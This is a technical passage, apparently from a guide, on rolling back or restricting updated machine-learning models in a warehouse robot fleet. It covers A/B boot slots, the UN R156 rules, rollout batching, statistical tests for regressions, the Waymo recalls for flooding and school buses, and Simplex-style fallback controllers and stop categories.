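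After a failed check, the robot stays in slot B, unconfirmed, until something restarts it. To bring back version 14, developers therefore have to make a failed check restart the computer, either repeatedly until the attempts run out or after marking the slot as bad. The *Integration checklist* for Mender, another open-source updater, describes a similar trial period that ends in either a commit or a failure. A newer edition of the checklist tells developers to test both outcomes on the device.

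Now suppose version 15 starts in a minute, passes every check and tears plastic bags. By the time the first bag tears, the updater has marked slot B as good and reset its count. Every later start succeeds, so the bootloader does not switch back. The Tesla in Halifax that would not leave its driveway had a fault of this type. Guidehouse Insights notes that the new version of Summon used only cameras, whereas the original also used radar and ultrasonic sensors. The software ran well enough to display error codes, so it would probably have passed a start-up check.

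If the supplier tried to close this gap by delaying confirmation until the robot had done enough work, the robot could switch from a good version 15 back to version 14. A single robot would take about 63 hours to make the 3,800 picks needed to tell a 2% drop rate from a 3% one. In that time it might restart several times for ordinary reasons, such as a flat battery or maintenance. Each unconfirmed start uses up an attempt, and the third such restart would trigger the switch back. Even without that problem, someone would have to decide how many torn bags are too many, and that decision needs evidence from the whole fleet.

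If a robot still runs but behaves worse after an update, a person or the fleet server has to order the rollback. If version 14 is still in slot A, either can use a command listed in ManKier's *rauc*, an online manual page, to make that slot active, and the robot then restarts into it. RAUC can also block downgrades by version number, which may obstruct a rollback after a regression, according to its documentation. The block does not apply to switching slots, because switching installs nothing.

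Slot A, now idle, holds version 14 only until the robot starts downloading version 16, which the updater writes over it. A contributor to the forum thread *Mender switch root fs partitions?* warns that an abandoned update can leave the old partition incomplete, and that forcing a rollback then leaves the device unable to start. Coveralls (2024) records a later change to Mender that makes rolling back after the commit step safe, but no updater can switch to a system that another download has overwritten. An operator with doubts about version 15 should therefore block further downloads until it decides whether to roll back, or keep a second copy of version 14 elsewhere on the robot.

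### The UN rule for failed vehicle updates

*UN R156*, a regulation from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires manufacturers of road vehicles to ensure that, if an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle can either "restore systems to their previous version" or "be placed into a safe state" (paragraph 7.2.2.1.1).

A manufacturer can comply with the rule without any rollback if the car can enter a safe state instead, although Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, summarised the rule as a duty to restore the previous version. The official Spanish edition, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), defines the safe state as an operating mode, after a part has failed, that does not involve an excessive level of risk. A car that stays parked until a technician arrives could meet that definition, even though its owner couldn't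 use it in the meantime.

The Regulation does not define a failed update, but it defines executing an update as installing and activating it. A failed update is therefore most naturally read as one that did not install or activate properly. On that reading, the legal duty covers much the same faults as the boot counter. It would not cover a version that installs properly but then drives worse, which is the most typical fault of retrained models.

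The Regulation applies to cars, lorries, buses, trailers and farm tractors that allow software updates, but not to warehouse robots. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the UN forum responsible for it has since adopted amendments that change the rules on software identification numbers.

### Replacing the whole system or only the model

Switching slots replaces the whole system image. If only the model has changed, the supplier can replace just the model's files.

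| | Whole system image | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Operating system, drivers, control software and the model | Weights, scaling, prompt and compiled engine |
| What stays the same | Firmware, safety controller, site data and fleet server | All of those, plus the operating system, drivers and control software |
| What restarts | The robot's main computer | The picking program |
| Automatic return after a failure | Built into the bootloader | Only if developers add it |

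A large model may not fit comfortably in the system slot. RAUC lets developers put application files, such as the model, in a separate pair of slots and tie each of those slots to a system slot, so the two always change together. This prevents the robot from starting version 14's model on version 15's system by accident.

RAUC can replace files independently of the system using artifact repositories, which are folders on a shared part of the disk. Its guide suggests them for large data files such as maps and videos, and a model could be handled the same way. The picking program opens the model through a link. RAUC stores the new files beside the old ones and then redirects the link in a single step, so the program never opens a half-changed folder. The weights, scaling file, prompt and engine should all be in that folder, because a link to the weights alone would allow the mismatch that makes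 the gripper sink.

Redirecting the link does not affect a model already in memory. The picking program has to restart before it uses the other version, and RAUC can run a script after installation to restart it.

The same feature can also delete the model a robot would switch back to. Each release specifies what the repository should contain, so installing version 15 can remove version 14. A supplier can avoid this by listing both models in the release under separate names. RAUC does not install a second copy of a file it already has, but the disk needs room for both models and for one temporary copy during installation.

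Replacing only the model is quicker, disrupts less, and keeps security fixes in the operating system. It works only if version 14 can run on the current system software. If the fault is in a camera driver that arrived with version 15, swapping models won't fix it. The bootloader also won't detect that the restored model has failed to load, because the computer has started normally. Developers have to add their own check that redirects the link or leaves picking switched off.

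Having both methods is worth the extra work for a fleet whose models change more often than its system software. The operator can restore the model alone when the manifest allows the earlier model to run with the current system software, and switch the whole image when it doesn't.

### The state the robot must be in

A robot should not switch versions in the middle of a pick. While it restarts, it has no learned policy and perhaps no motion control, so it must already be in a state that needs neither.

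The robot first puts down whatever it is holding. Some grippers open when they lose power or their software restarts, which would drop the item. If the gripper stays closed, version 14 will start with an item in its hand and no record of having picked it up.

The robot then moves into a posture it can hold without control. The warehouse robots fold their arms over their bases. A legged robot lies down, and a humanoid may need a rack to support it.

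The safety controller must block motion throughout the switch. The software being replaced cannot do this reliably, particularly if it is faulty. The block should also stay in place after a restart into either slot, because the robot can return to the earlier version automatically at night, with nobody nearby. UNECE has a similar rule for road vehicles. If updating while driving may be unsafe, the manufacturer must show how it will prevent driving during the update.

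The robot's battery needs enough charge to recover from a failed update. UNECE requires enough power to complete the update and also to return to the previous version or reach a safe state. Suppose the new version fails to start three times, taking three minutes each time, and the earlier version then needs five minutes to start and pass its checks. The robot would be unable to drive to a charger for 14 minutes, so it is safest to switch versions while the robot is charging.

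After the switch, the robot must not resume its old task automatically. The fleet server may still list a half-finished pick, but the item could have moved or a person could have taken it. The server should return the job to its queue, and the robot should work out its position again and wait for a new order.

Switching versions sometimes also requires a technician, for instance to recalibrate a camera. UNECE allows an over-the-air update that needs such work to proceed only when a person with the necessary skill is present or in control of the process. The same rule would suit a warehouse, where it would prevent robots from switching overnight and then waiting until morning to be calibrated.

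### Rolling back 40 robots

Suppose the operator decides to return all 40 robots to version 14. They all have their original grippers, and version 14 is still in every idle slot. Three robots are offline because one is in repair, one is switched off and one is in a corner without a radio signal.

The operator first stops the rollout of version 15, because the update server might otherwise send it again to a robot that has just switched back. The operator also pauses picking before the rollback, so that a slower rollback reduces output but does not damage more goods.

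The times for one robot might look like this.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Put down any load and drive to a service bay | 3 |
| Fold the arm, block motion and check the battery | 1 |
| Restart from the other slot | 3 |
| Run the health checks | 2 |
| Make test picks under supervision | 6 |
| Total | 15 |

The restart takes only a fifth of the total time. If replacing only the model cut the restart and checks from five minutes to two, each robot would still need 12 minutes instead of 15, because the driving and test picks would take as long as before.

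One robot should switch back first, preferably one with standard hardware that works in a quiet aisle with a technician nearby. After the 15-minute switch, the technician watches it do ordinary work for another 15 minutes. At one pick a minute, that is too few picks to measure a drop rate, but a wrong scaling file or an unreadable map would probably show up within the first few picks.

The remaining 36 reachable robots can then follow in batches.

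| Batches after the first robot | Time until all 37 are back | Picks lost if waiting robots stay paused |
|---|---|---|
| Six batches of 6 | 2 hours | 2,985 |
| Three batches of 12 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 2,175 |
| One batch of 36 | 45 minutes | 1,635 |

Switching all 37 robots at once without a trial would take 15 minutes and lose only 555 picks. The trial adds at least 1,080 lost picks, because 36 robots wait an extra 30 minutes. The extra loss is worth accepting, since without a trial an error in the rollback would reach every robot at once.

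Larger batches have better figures in the table, but a batch of 36 needs 36 service bays and enough people to watch 36 arms. Small batches also lose much less working time if the fault affects only bags, because the waiting robots can then keep picking boxed goods with version 15 and each robot stops only for its own 15 minutes. With batches of six, 31 of the 37 reachable robots keep working while people pick the bags. The operator should spread each batch over several aisles so that no part of the warehouse loses all its robots at once.

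The plan changes if the robots no longer have version 14 and must download it over the warehouse's shared connection. If all 37 download at once, none can switch for more than 11 hours. If they download one after another, the last robot finishes no sooner, but the first is ready after 19 minutes and another every 19 minutes after that.

The three offline robots still have version 15 active, so the fleet server should check each robot's version when it reconnects and give it no picking jobs until it has switched and passed its tests. The check should use what the robot itself reports, because the server's records may be out of date. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), on the Indian rules for vehicle software updates, notes that manufacturers must check an update against a vehicle's last known configuration but may not know its actual one, because an owner or mechanic may have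 modified it. Similarly, the robot in repair may come back with a different gripper.

Until the last robot has switched, both versions run in the same building. The fleet server has to track which version each robot runs so that it can send bagged goods only to robots with version 14. It should also record the version with every pick, or nobody will be able to tell later which version tore a bag. If version 14 cannot read the item records that version 15 writes, robots still on version 15 have to stop adding to those records until they switch.

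## Deciding whether to roll back

The warehouse can lose almost 3,000 picks by returning the robots to version 14, even if every switch succeeds. The operator accepts this loss because it believes that the damage to bags came with version 15, that version 14 does not cause it, and that version 14 can still do today's work. If any of these beliefs is false, the fleet may lose the picks and go on damaging goods. Pausing the robots makes sense even if all three are false, so the operator should do that first whenever someone could get hurt.

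### Did the fault come with the update?

The bags began to tear the morning after the update, so the update may be the cause, but the timing alone proves little. If the packaging supplier switched to thinner plastic that same week, version 14 would tear the new bags too, and rolling back to it would leave the operator with an older model and the same damage.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, distinguish two causes of this kind. In real drift, the right response to the same input changes. For example, a bag may look the same but need a gentler grip. In data corruption, a fault alters the inputs but not the right responses, as when grease on a lens blurs the camera image. Going back to version 14 fixes neither problem. Retraining can help with drift, but retraining on blurred images fits the model to the dirty lens. Someone who only counts failures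 cannot tell which problem the robot has.

The best test runs both versions in the same place at the same time. If the supplier updates 20 robots first and leaves the other 20 on version 14 in the same aisles, thinner plastic will affect both groups, but a fault in version 15 will affect only the updated robots. An operator that updates all 40 overnight can compare version 15 only with records from earlier days, when the bags may have been different. It can partly restore the side-by-side comparison by switching a few robots back to version 14 as a trial. Comparing the versions on stored camera images is a weaker test because it cannot show whether a bag would have torn.

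### Does the earlier version lack the fault?

A newly noticed fault may be years old. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the flood carried the car away and that Waymo temporarily suspended service in San Antonio.

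The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with two generations of the driving system and production dates from March 2022 to the day of the incident. Waymo did not identify a release that introduced the fault. Rolling back to software from a month or a year earlier would therefore have left the cars just as likely to drive into a flood.

Waymo instead restricted the cars the same day, using weather rules and map changes to keep them off fast roads at times and places with an elevated flood risk. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the remedy was still under development, and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Waymo therefore had to rely on the restriction for at least three weeks without a finished fix.

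This was possible because the danger came with recognisable conditions. Waymo only needed to know when and where deep water was likely, not why the software misjudged it. But the restriction can miss floods that happen outside those conditions, such as when a water main bursts on a dry day. It also prevents trips on roads that would have stayed passable. Caution on the road can obstruct other drivers too. In early May, according to FOX 7 Austin, a Waymo car blocked traffic in front of water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble. It is unclear whether the new restrictions had anything to do with that.

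In the warehouse, the operator should search August's records for torn bags before it blames version 15. Version 14 may have torn just as many, and the packing staff may have quietly replaced them. In that case, it is better to restrict the robots to boxed goods while the supplier trains version 16.

### Does the earlier version still suit the site?

Qin and colleagues warn that a restored skill may no longer match its surroundings. This risk grows the longer the new version has been in use. On the morning after an update, little has changed. After three months, staff may have packed the shelves more tightly because version 15 could handle narrow gaps, and electricians may have fitted lamps of a different colour. Rolling back would then expose version 14 to both changes for the first time, on 40 robots at once.

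For this reason, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a proposal for managing updates to robots and similar systems, defines rollback as restoring the earlier version and then verifying the policy state again. In the warehouse, the first robot switched back can provide part of this check. The technician should test it on the tightest shelves and the newest goods, because a few easy picks would only confirm that the software runs.

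### How many picks the evidence takes

Suppose version 14 succeeds in 95% of picks and version 15 in 90%, so that failures have doubled. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of trials needed with each version is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor 7.85 is for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here *n* is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or roughly 430 picks with each version.

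Thirty picks with each version are too few for a reliable comparison. On average, version 14 would fail 1.5 times and version 15 three times, but in about 31% of such comparisons, version 15 would have no more failures than version 14. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a research team uses 50 trials per policy on real robots, a number it chose by convention rather than calculation. By the formula above, 50 trials would reliably reveal a fall from 95% only if the new rate were about 76% or lower.

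On a test bench, engineers can run fewer trials by giving both versions the same item in the same position. According to the survey, detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 such matched pairs, fewer trials than two independent groups would need.

The whole fleet makes 430 picks in about 11 minutes, so an overall loss of five points shows up quickly. A loss confined to bags takes longer to detect. If one pick in twenty involves a bag and half the fleet runs each version, it takes just over seven hours to collect 430 bag picks for each version. By then, version 15 will have failed on about 22 more bags than version 14.

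A supervisor may not want to wait that long and instead check the figures every hour. But if she acts on the first difference that passes the 5% test, ten checks raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. Sequential tests solve this problem. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine* (2025) introduced one for comparing two robot policies that adapts the number of trials to the difficulty of the comparison. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to measures more detailed than success or failure. A bag that slips in the gripper but does not fall counts as a success in a binary score, although the slip may be the first sign of trouble.

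An operator can also act on weaker evidence than a researcher would publish. Suppose version 16 is ten days away and the fleet, working 16 hours a day, will make 384,000 picks before then. One extra failure in every hundred picks means 3,840 failures. If each failure is as bad as five lost picks, keeping a faulty version 15 loses the equivalent of 19,200 picks, compared with 2,985 for the slowest rollback plan. If version 15 has no advantage of its own, rolling back is worthwhile if the operator thinks it has more than about a 16% chance of fixing the fault.

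Rollback will fix the problem only if all three premises hold. An operator who is 80% confident in each, with independent doubts, should be about 51% confident that all three hold, which is still far above the 16% threshold for rolling back. That threshold rises if version 15 also improves something else or closes a security hole. Even when rollback would work, a less disruptive restriction may be better.

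### A release gate and a rollback detector, measured

Software can make these comparisons automatically, as in the release gate and performance-dip detector that Qin and colleagues tested. They used the hardest of their six simulated tasks, in which two arms insert a peg into a hole, and compared three ways of managing releases over four runs with different random seeds. Each run had 13 rounds of training, and each round produced a new candidate version. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, they added random noise to the candidate's weights, which produced twelve worsened versions across the four runs.

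| Method | What happened to the twelve worsened versions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every version | All went into use | Average reward fell 14.5% |
| Gate before release | None went into use | The gate refused 22.5% of unaltered candidates |
| Detector after release | All went into use; the detector reversed nine | Average reward fell 17.6% when they went into use |

For each candidate version, the gate ran 30 fresh attempts with the candidate and 30 with the current version. Each attempt received a reward, which is a graded score of how well it went. The gate accepted the candidate if its average reward was no more than 10% below the current version's.

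The researchers had calibrated the noise to exceed this limit, and the measured losses ranged from 16.0% to 36.4%, so stopping all twelve is weak evidence that subtler faults would be stopped. The 22.5% refusal rate is more informative, though it averages four runs with very different rates of 0%, 0%, 40% and 50%. Some of the refusals may have been right, because training can make a policy worse without any added noise, and nobody established that the refused candidates were good.

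The detector compared each new version's reward with the median of the previous three rounds and restored the earlier version if the reward was more than 15% lower. It raised no false alarms. It caught all three worsened versions in three of the four runs but none in the other, where the reward fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%. Because all the misses came from one run, the twelve tests are closer to four independent observations than to twelve.

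The misses follow from the threshold, because a rule that reacts only to losses above 15% always misses a loss of 14%. Qin and colleagues confirmed this by adding different amounts of noise to the final version of the policy from each run. At the four lowest noise levels, no loss reached 15% and the detector never reacted. A lower threshold would catch more losses, but it would also react to chance variation. When the team retested the unaltered versions, the average for one run was about 10% above its own baseline.

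A relative threshold of this kind would be too lax for the warehouse. A 15% fall from a 95% success rate leaves about 81%, so failures could almost quadruple before the detector reacted. A limit on failures, such as an alarm when the rate of torn bags doubles, would be much stricter.

The moving baseline can also hide a gradual decline. If every release is 7% worse than the one before, each is only about 13.5% below the median of the previous three. After five releases, performance has fallen by 30% without triggering an alarm. The operator should therefore also compare each release with a fixed reference, such as the version it accepted when the robots arrived.

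A detector reacts only after a bad version is in use, so Qin and colleagues recommend checking versions before release and keeping rollback as a backup. But checks before release have drawbacks beyond the candidates they reject. Sadeghian and colleagues compared ways of responding to declining models on 13 data streams, none of them from robots. In their full method, every retrained model had to pass a two-stage trial before it replaced the old one, and failure led to a rollback. When a retraining counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the trial, and rollback with it, improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. When retraining was penalized more heavily, the full method beat each of three simpler methods on four streams.

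Replacing a model probably involves more delay and risk in robots than in many other systems, because retraining takes days and a bad release can break things. Still, every extra check has a drawback, since the old model keeps making its own mistakes while the new one waits to be released.

The same study separates rollbacks by cause. If corrupted data caused the rollback, retraining stays blocked until the data recover or a time limit expires, but after an ordinary drop in quality, an emergency rule can end the wait early. In a follow-up test on one stream, learning resumed when the block was lifted according to its cause, but not when the waiting period was fixed. A warehouse should also record why it withdrew version 15. If the reason was dirty lenses, it can reinstate the version once they are clean.

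### What to monitor

Qin and colleagues also gave their simulated robots a safety filter, a program that checked each action against a set of rules and changed or blocked it if necessary. They fed it deliberately unsafe actions in 50 attempts at each of six tasks, and repeated the attempts with the filter off. On the five tasks that used one arm, the filter prevented 98% to 100% of the rule violations. However, the robots never completed a task with the filter on.

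The cause was a keep-out zone across the middle of the workspace. Whenever the arm was in or near the zone, the filter replaced the whole action with no movement. This happened on 75% to 100% of steps, depending on the task, so the robot barely moved and had little opportunity to break rules. On the task with two arms, the filter prevented only 35% of violations because it monitored only one arm.

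The discarded actions are stronger evidence than the zero success rate, because they show directly that the filter was stopping the robot. Even without the filter, the robots failed every attempt on five of the six tasks, and four of the tasks used untrained policies. On the sixth task, success fell from 2% to zero with the filter, a difference of one attempt in 50.

The lesson for monitoring is to pair every measure of harm with a measure of useful work. If version 15 simply refuses difficult bags, torn bags fall to zero and people do the picking. For each version, the warehouse should therefore track at least:

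- torn and dropped goods per hundred attempts
- completed picks per hour
- refused items and calls for human help
- stops by the safety controller

It should break these figures down by robot and type of packaging. A rise in safety stops needs investigation, because the arm may be moving more dangerously or a protective zone may be in the wrong place. Qin and colleagues recommend testing any new limit with a movement known to be good before testing it with bad ones. In their case, one ordinary reach across the table would have exposed the misplaced zone.

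Monitoring can also fail. If the program that counts torn bags crashes, its record may show no torn bags even when the robots are tearing them. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) tested this kind of failure by crashing the source of performance figures during the trial of a new version. All 50 runs returned to the old version when the software had a guard that counted missing data as failure, and the new version stayed active in all 50 runs without it. Since the guard is a fixed piece of program logic, 50 runs prove little more than one. Missing data should still count as failure during a trial period. Once a version has proved itself, it is better to have a technician deal with a lost data feed than to roll back 40 robots.

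### School buses and the case for fixing forward

A company may choose to issue a new release rather than roll back, even when the old release lacks the fault. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes set off too soon after stopping for school buses with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it misclassified some cars as being in a bus's way.

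The release spread soon after the summer holidays, when school buses return to the roads, so timing alone would have been poor evidence that it was at fault. Waymo's case is stronger because its engineers identified the mechanism. They recorded the first known event on 22 September and had developed a correction by the end of October. On 30 October, a company committee decided to deploy the correction outside the normal release schedule, and it reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

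Waymo does not explain why it did not roll back. One plausible reason is that the earlier release was ten weeks old, and restoring it would have undone every other change made since, including changes to prediction that affect far more than school buses. The correction was also narrow and nearly ready. But cars kept the known fault until the staged rollout reached them. Police and other authorities issued 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, so the last came during the rollout. Although a staged release limits the damage from a bad correction, it also prolongs the damage from the original fault, which is a good reason to restrict the function in the meantime.

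The school district in Austin, Texas, asked for such a restriction. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district had counted five more violations by 20 November and demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it had a better fix. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but the violations continued into January. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused to stop during those hours. The company pointed out that there had been no collisions and said its performance had improved since the update.

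One of the January cases had a cause outside the driving software. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a car had stopped on 12 January and sent a request for help to a remote assistant. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus. Restoring the August software would not have corrected that answer. Keeping the cars off the road at school times would have prevented this incident and those caused by the software, even before anyone had identified the cause. It would also have removed about eight hours of service on each school day, which is a large loss, but children were crossing the road at those times.

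On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator acted because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the correction had reached every car. The correction may still have worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the correction could be almost a year, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if their rate had dropped sharply. The case shows why an operator should keep measuring after a fix and decide in advance what result would count as failure.

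### Which action suits which fault

The actions below assume that people have already used the emergency stop where a robot posed an immediate danger.

| Fault | First action | Lasting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It came with the update; the earlier version lacks it and still suits the site | Pause or restrict | Roll back |
| It is in every available version but occurs only in recognisable conditions, like the flooded roads | Restrict | Fix forward, then lift the restriction |
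| It is in every available version and could occur anywhere | Deactivate if the harm is serious | Fix forward |
| It came with the update, but the earlier version has a serious security or safety flaw | Restrict or deactivate | Fix forward |
| It is narrow, its cause is known and a correction is nearly ready, like the school-bus fault | Restrict until every robot has the correction | Fix forward in stages |
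| A dirty camera or worn gripper affects some robots | Pause those robots | Clean or repair them and keep the current version |
| The goods or the building have changed, and both versions fail | Restrict to work the robots still do well | Fix forward with new training data |
| A person or another system gives the robot wrong information | Restrict | Correct the procedure or the other system |
| The cause is unknown and the harm is slight | Restrict and compare both versions side by side | Depends on the comparison |
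| The cause is unknown and the harm is serious | Deactivate | Depends on the investigation |
| Performance data stop arriving during the trial of a new version | Pause the trial | Roll back, repair the monitoring and try again |

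## What the robot does when the model is switched off

A pause, a deactivation or a rollback can reach a robot at any moment. When the supervisor pauses picking on all 40 robots, some are idle, some are driving at 1.5 m/s, and others have an arm inside a shelf or a box in the gripper. Each needs a local fallback, which is what the robot does using only its on-board systems when the model is disabled or unreachable. The fallback should end in a safe state, a condition the robot can hold without danger to anyone until help arrives.

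### How a simpler controller takes over

The best-known design for this handover was first developed to deal with bad software updates. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that rejected a proven improvement because the last change to its control software had halted production. The paper's Simplex architecture lets engineers install a new controller on a running machine even if the new controller contains errors. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies it to equipment for making semiconductors.

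The usual protection at the time was to run identical software on several computers and use the majority's output. This guards against a broken computer but not against a design error, because every copy contains the same error. Three computers running version 15 would all output the same wrong grip. Voting also complicates upgrades. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the old version outvotes the new one. If they upgrade the majority, the machine follows the new version, including any bugs in it.

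Simplex instead pairs two different controllers. The unverified controller, which in the warehouse is the learned policy, performs better but may fail. The verified controller is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. A switching rule monitors the machine and gives control to the verified controller while that controller can still handle the situation. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the two controllers need not offer the same functions. The robot's verified controller therefore only has to bring the arm and wheels to a safe state, and doesn't have to pick anything.

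Sometimes the verified controller can do the whole job, though less well. Foo's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, on Sha's later paper of the same name, give the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight-control software has a sophisticated new primary controller and a secondary one based on the older 747. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

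The arrangement fails if the learned policy can reach the motors by another route. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, make this an explicit assumption. A proposed action reaches the motors only if a separate gate has approved it, and otherwise the fallback takes over. Under further conditions on the gate and the fallback, they prove that

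chance of a safety violation ≤ *α*₁ + *α*₂ + … + *α*ₜ + *η*.

Each *α* limits the chance that the gate's approved set contains an unsafe action at one decision, and *η* is the remaining risk in the design of the fallback. Neither depends on the policy, so the operator can replace version 15 with version 14, even mid-run, without repeating the gate's safety argument.

The terms add up quickly, though. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. Even if *α* is one in a million, the bound for the shift is about 29%. The true risk may be far lower, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the arm is safe to stand beside.

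Simplex can also return control to the learned policy. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a version, built for a pendulum and a small rover, in which the monitor switches back to the neural network once its safety check passes. This is suitable after a single bad output, but it would undo a deactivation, so the robot needs a separate lock that the monitor cannot release.

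### Switching while there is still room

Foo lists three conditions for a successful switch. The verified controller must receive control before the machine leaves its permitted states, it must be able to control the machine from its state at that moment, and the machine must then stay within the permitted states on its way to the target. The states that meet all three conditions form the recovery region. A rule that waits until the machine reaches the edge of the permitted states acts too late, because the verified controller may no longer be able to keep the machine within them.

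Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a shelf at 1.5 m/s. It takes 0.3 seconds to begin braking and then slows by 1 m/s every second. For speed *v*, delay *t* and braking *a*, the stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5²/(2 × 1) = 0.45 + 1.125 ≈ 1.6 m.

The robot is in a permitted state until it touches the shelf. At this speed, its recovery region ends about 1.6 m from the shelf.

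| Distance from the shelf when the switch begins | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.6 m | The robot stops just short of the shelf |
| 1.4 m | It hits the shelf at 0.6 m/s |
| 1.0 m | It hits at 1.1 m/s |
| 0.4 m | It hits at 1.5 m/s, before the brakes act |

The region also depends on the robot's condition. If a heavy load or a dusty floor halves the braking, the robot needs 2.7 m to stop. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change a machine's behaviour so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. The switching rule should therefore assume worn brakes and a full load. A lower speed helps most, because at 0.5 m/s the robot stops within 0.3 m.

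Switching too early is also a problem, because it takes control from a policy that was working properly. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this for mobile robots by computing the recovery region during operation to suit the current context. They also let the robot choose among several verified controllers. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

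Engineers can calculate the region for machines with a good mathematical model. They search for the largest ellipsoid of speeds and positions that fits inside the permitted states and that the machine never leaves under the verified controller. Nesti and colleagues used this type of calculation for their pendulum, but gave the rover a simpler safety envelope, which can limit speed and the distance to obstacles. The warehouse robots would probably need the simpler method too, because an arm that handles soft bags is harder to model than a pendulum.

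### What happens to motor power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | Motor power | Effect on the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Mechanical brakes clamp the arm's joints; wheels without such brakes coast |
| 1 | Stays on while the motors slow the machine, then goes off | The arm and wheels slow under control, then the brakes hold them |
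| 2 | Stays on during the stop and afterwards | The motors hold the arm still |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0 depends least on software, but it isn't always the safest. If the robot coasts and slows by only 0.2 m/s every second, it travels 6.1 m before it stops, instead of 1.6 m. A category 1 stop avoids this as long as the motor drives still work. If they don't, a timer should cut the power anyway and leave any remaining braking to the mechanical brakes.

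The European Union's machinery Regulation makes a similar distinction without the category numbers. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to the motors concerned. If the work requires power to stay on, the machine must monitor and maintain the stop. Monitoring matters for an arm in a category 2 stop because the software that holds it still could also move it. These rules do not apply to driving a mobile machine, for which the Regulation requires safe braking under all the loads, speeds, floors and slopes the design allows for.

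### Fallbacks that do more than stop

A stopped robot may still block an aisle or hold a box at head height. The simplest addition to stopping is to hold position, with the motors keeping the arm where it is. This needs only power and joint measurements, and it gives the robot time to check whether the model will return. But it uses the battery, and a person who walks up to the still arm may assume it has no power.

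Setting down the load removes the risk of dropping it. The robot should not need to look for a free place, because it may have relied on the disabled model to recognise one. If each warehouse robot has a tray on its base, always in the same position relative to the arm, a programmer can teach the motion in advance. The robot can then lower a box into the tray using only joint and force measurements, provided the tray has room.

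A refuge is a place where a parked robot obstructs nobody. These robots can reach one with picking switched off, because they navigate with a laser scanner and a stored map. A robot that uses learned navigation can't reach one if the operator has disabled that function, unless it also has conventional navigation. Refuges can also fill up, since 40 robots that leave the aisles together need 40 places. Without the fleet server, two robots may head for the same place, so a robot that has lost its connection may do better to stop at the side of the aisle.

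With the model switched off, the robot can still do some of its work using conventional programming. The factory in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* already uses pre-taught motions for its repeatable steps. In the warehouse, a programmed routine could pick boxes of known size from marked positions while people handle the bags. The routine will be slower than version 15 and handle fewer types of goods. It also needs maintenance, because after a year without use it may rely on shelf positions that have since changed.

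Human control is the most flexible fallback, but it is the first to run short of capacity. If all 40 robots request help at once, two remote staff who spend five minutes on each robot will need 100 minutes to help them all. Each robot therefore has to be safe while it waits.

The European Union also allows a remote supervisor to use an autonomous mobile machine's supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, and its protective devices must be working. A supervisor could use the function to drive a robot out of an aisle, but not to finish its picks. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. On a strict reading, a robot that has lost its connection might not be allowed to drive itself to a refuge, so manufacturers should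 settle this question before they rely on the robot doing so.

### The independence test

A fallback is useful only if it still works after the failure that triggers it, so it must not depend on the disabled model, the network or any sensor data that only the disabled model processes.

| Fallback | What it needs | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled stop | Motor drives, brakes and wheel or joint measurements | Yes |
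| Hold position | The same, with motor power throughout | Yes, while the battery lasts |
| Set the box in the robot's own tray | A pre-taught motion and force measurements | Yes |
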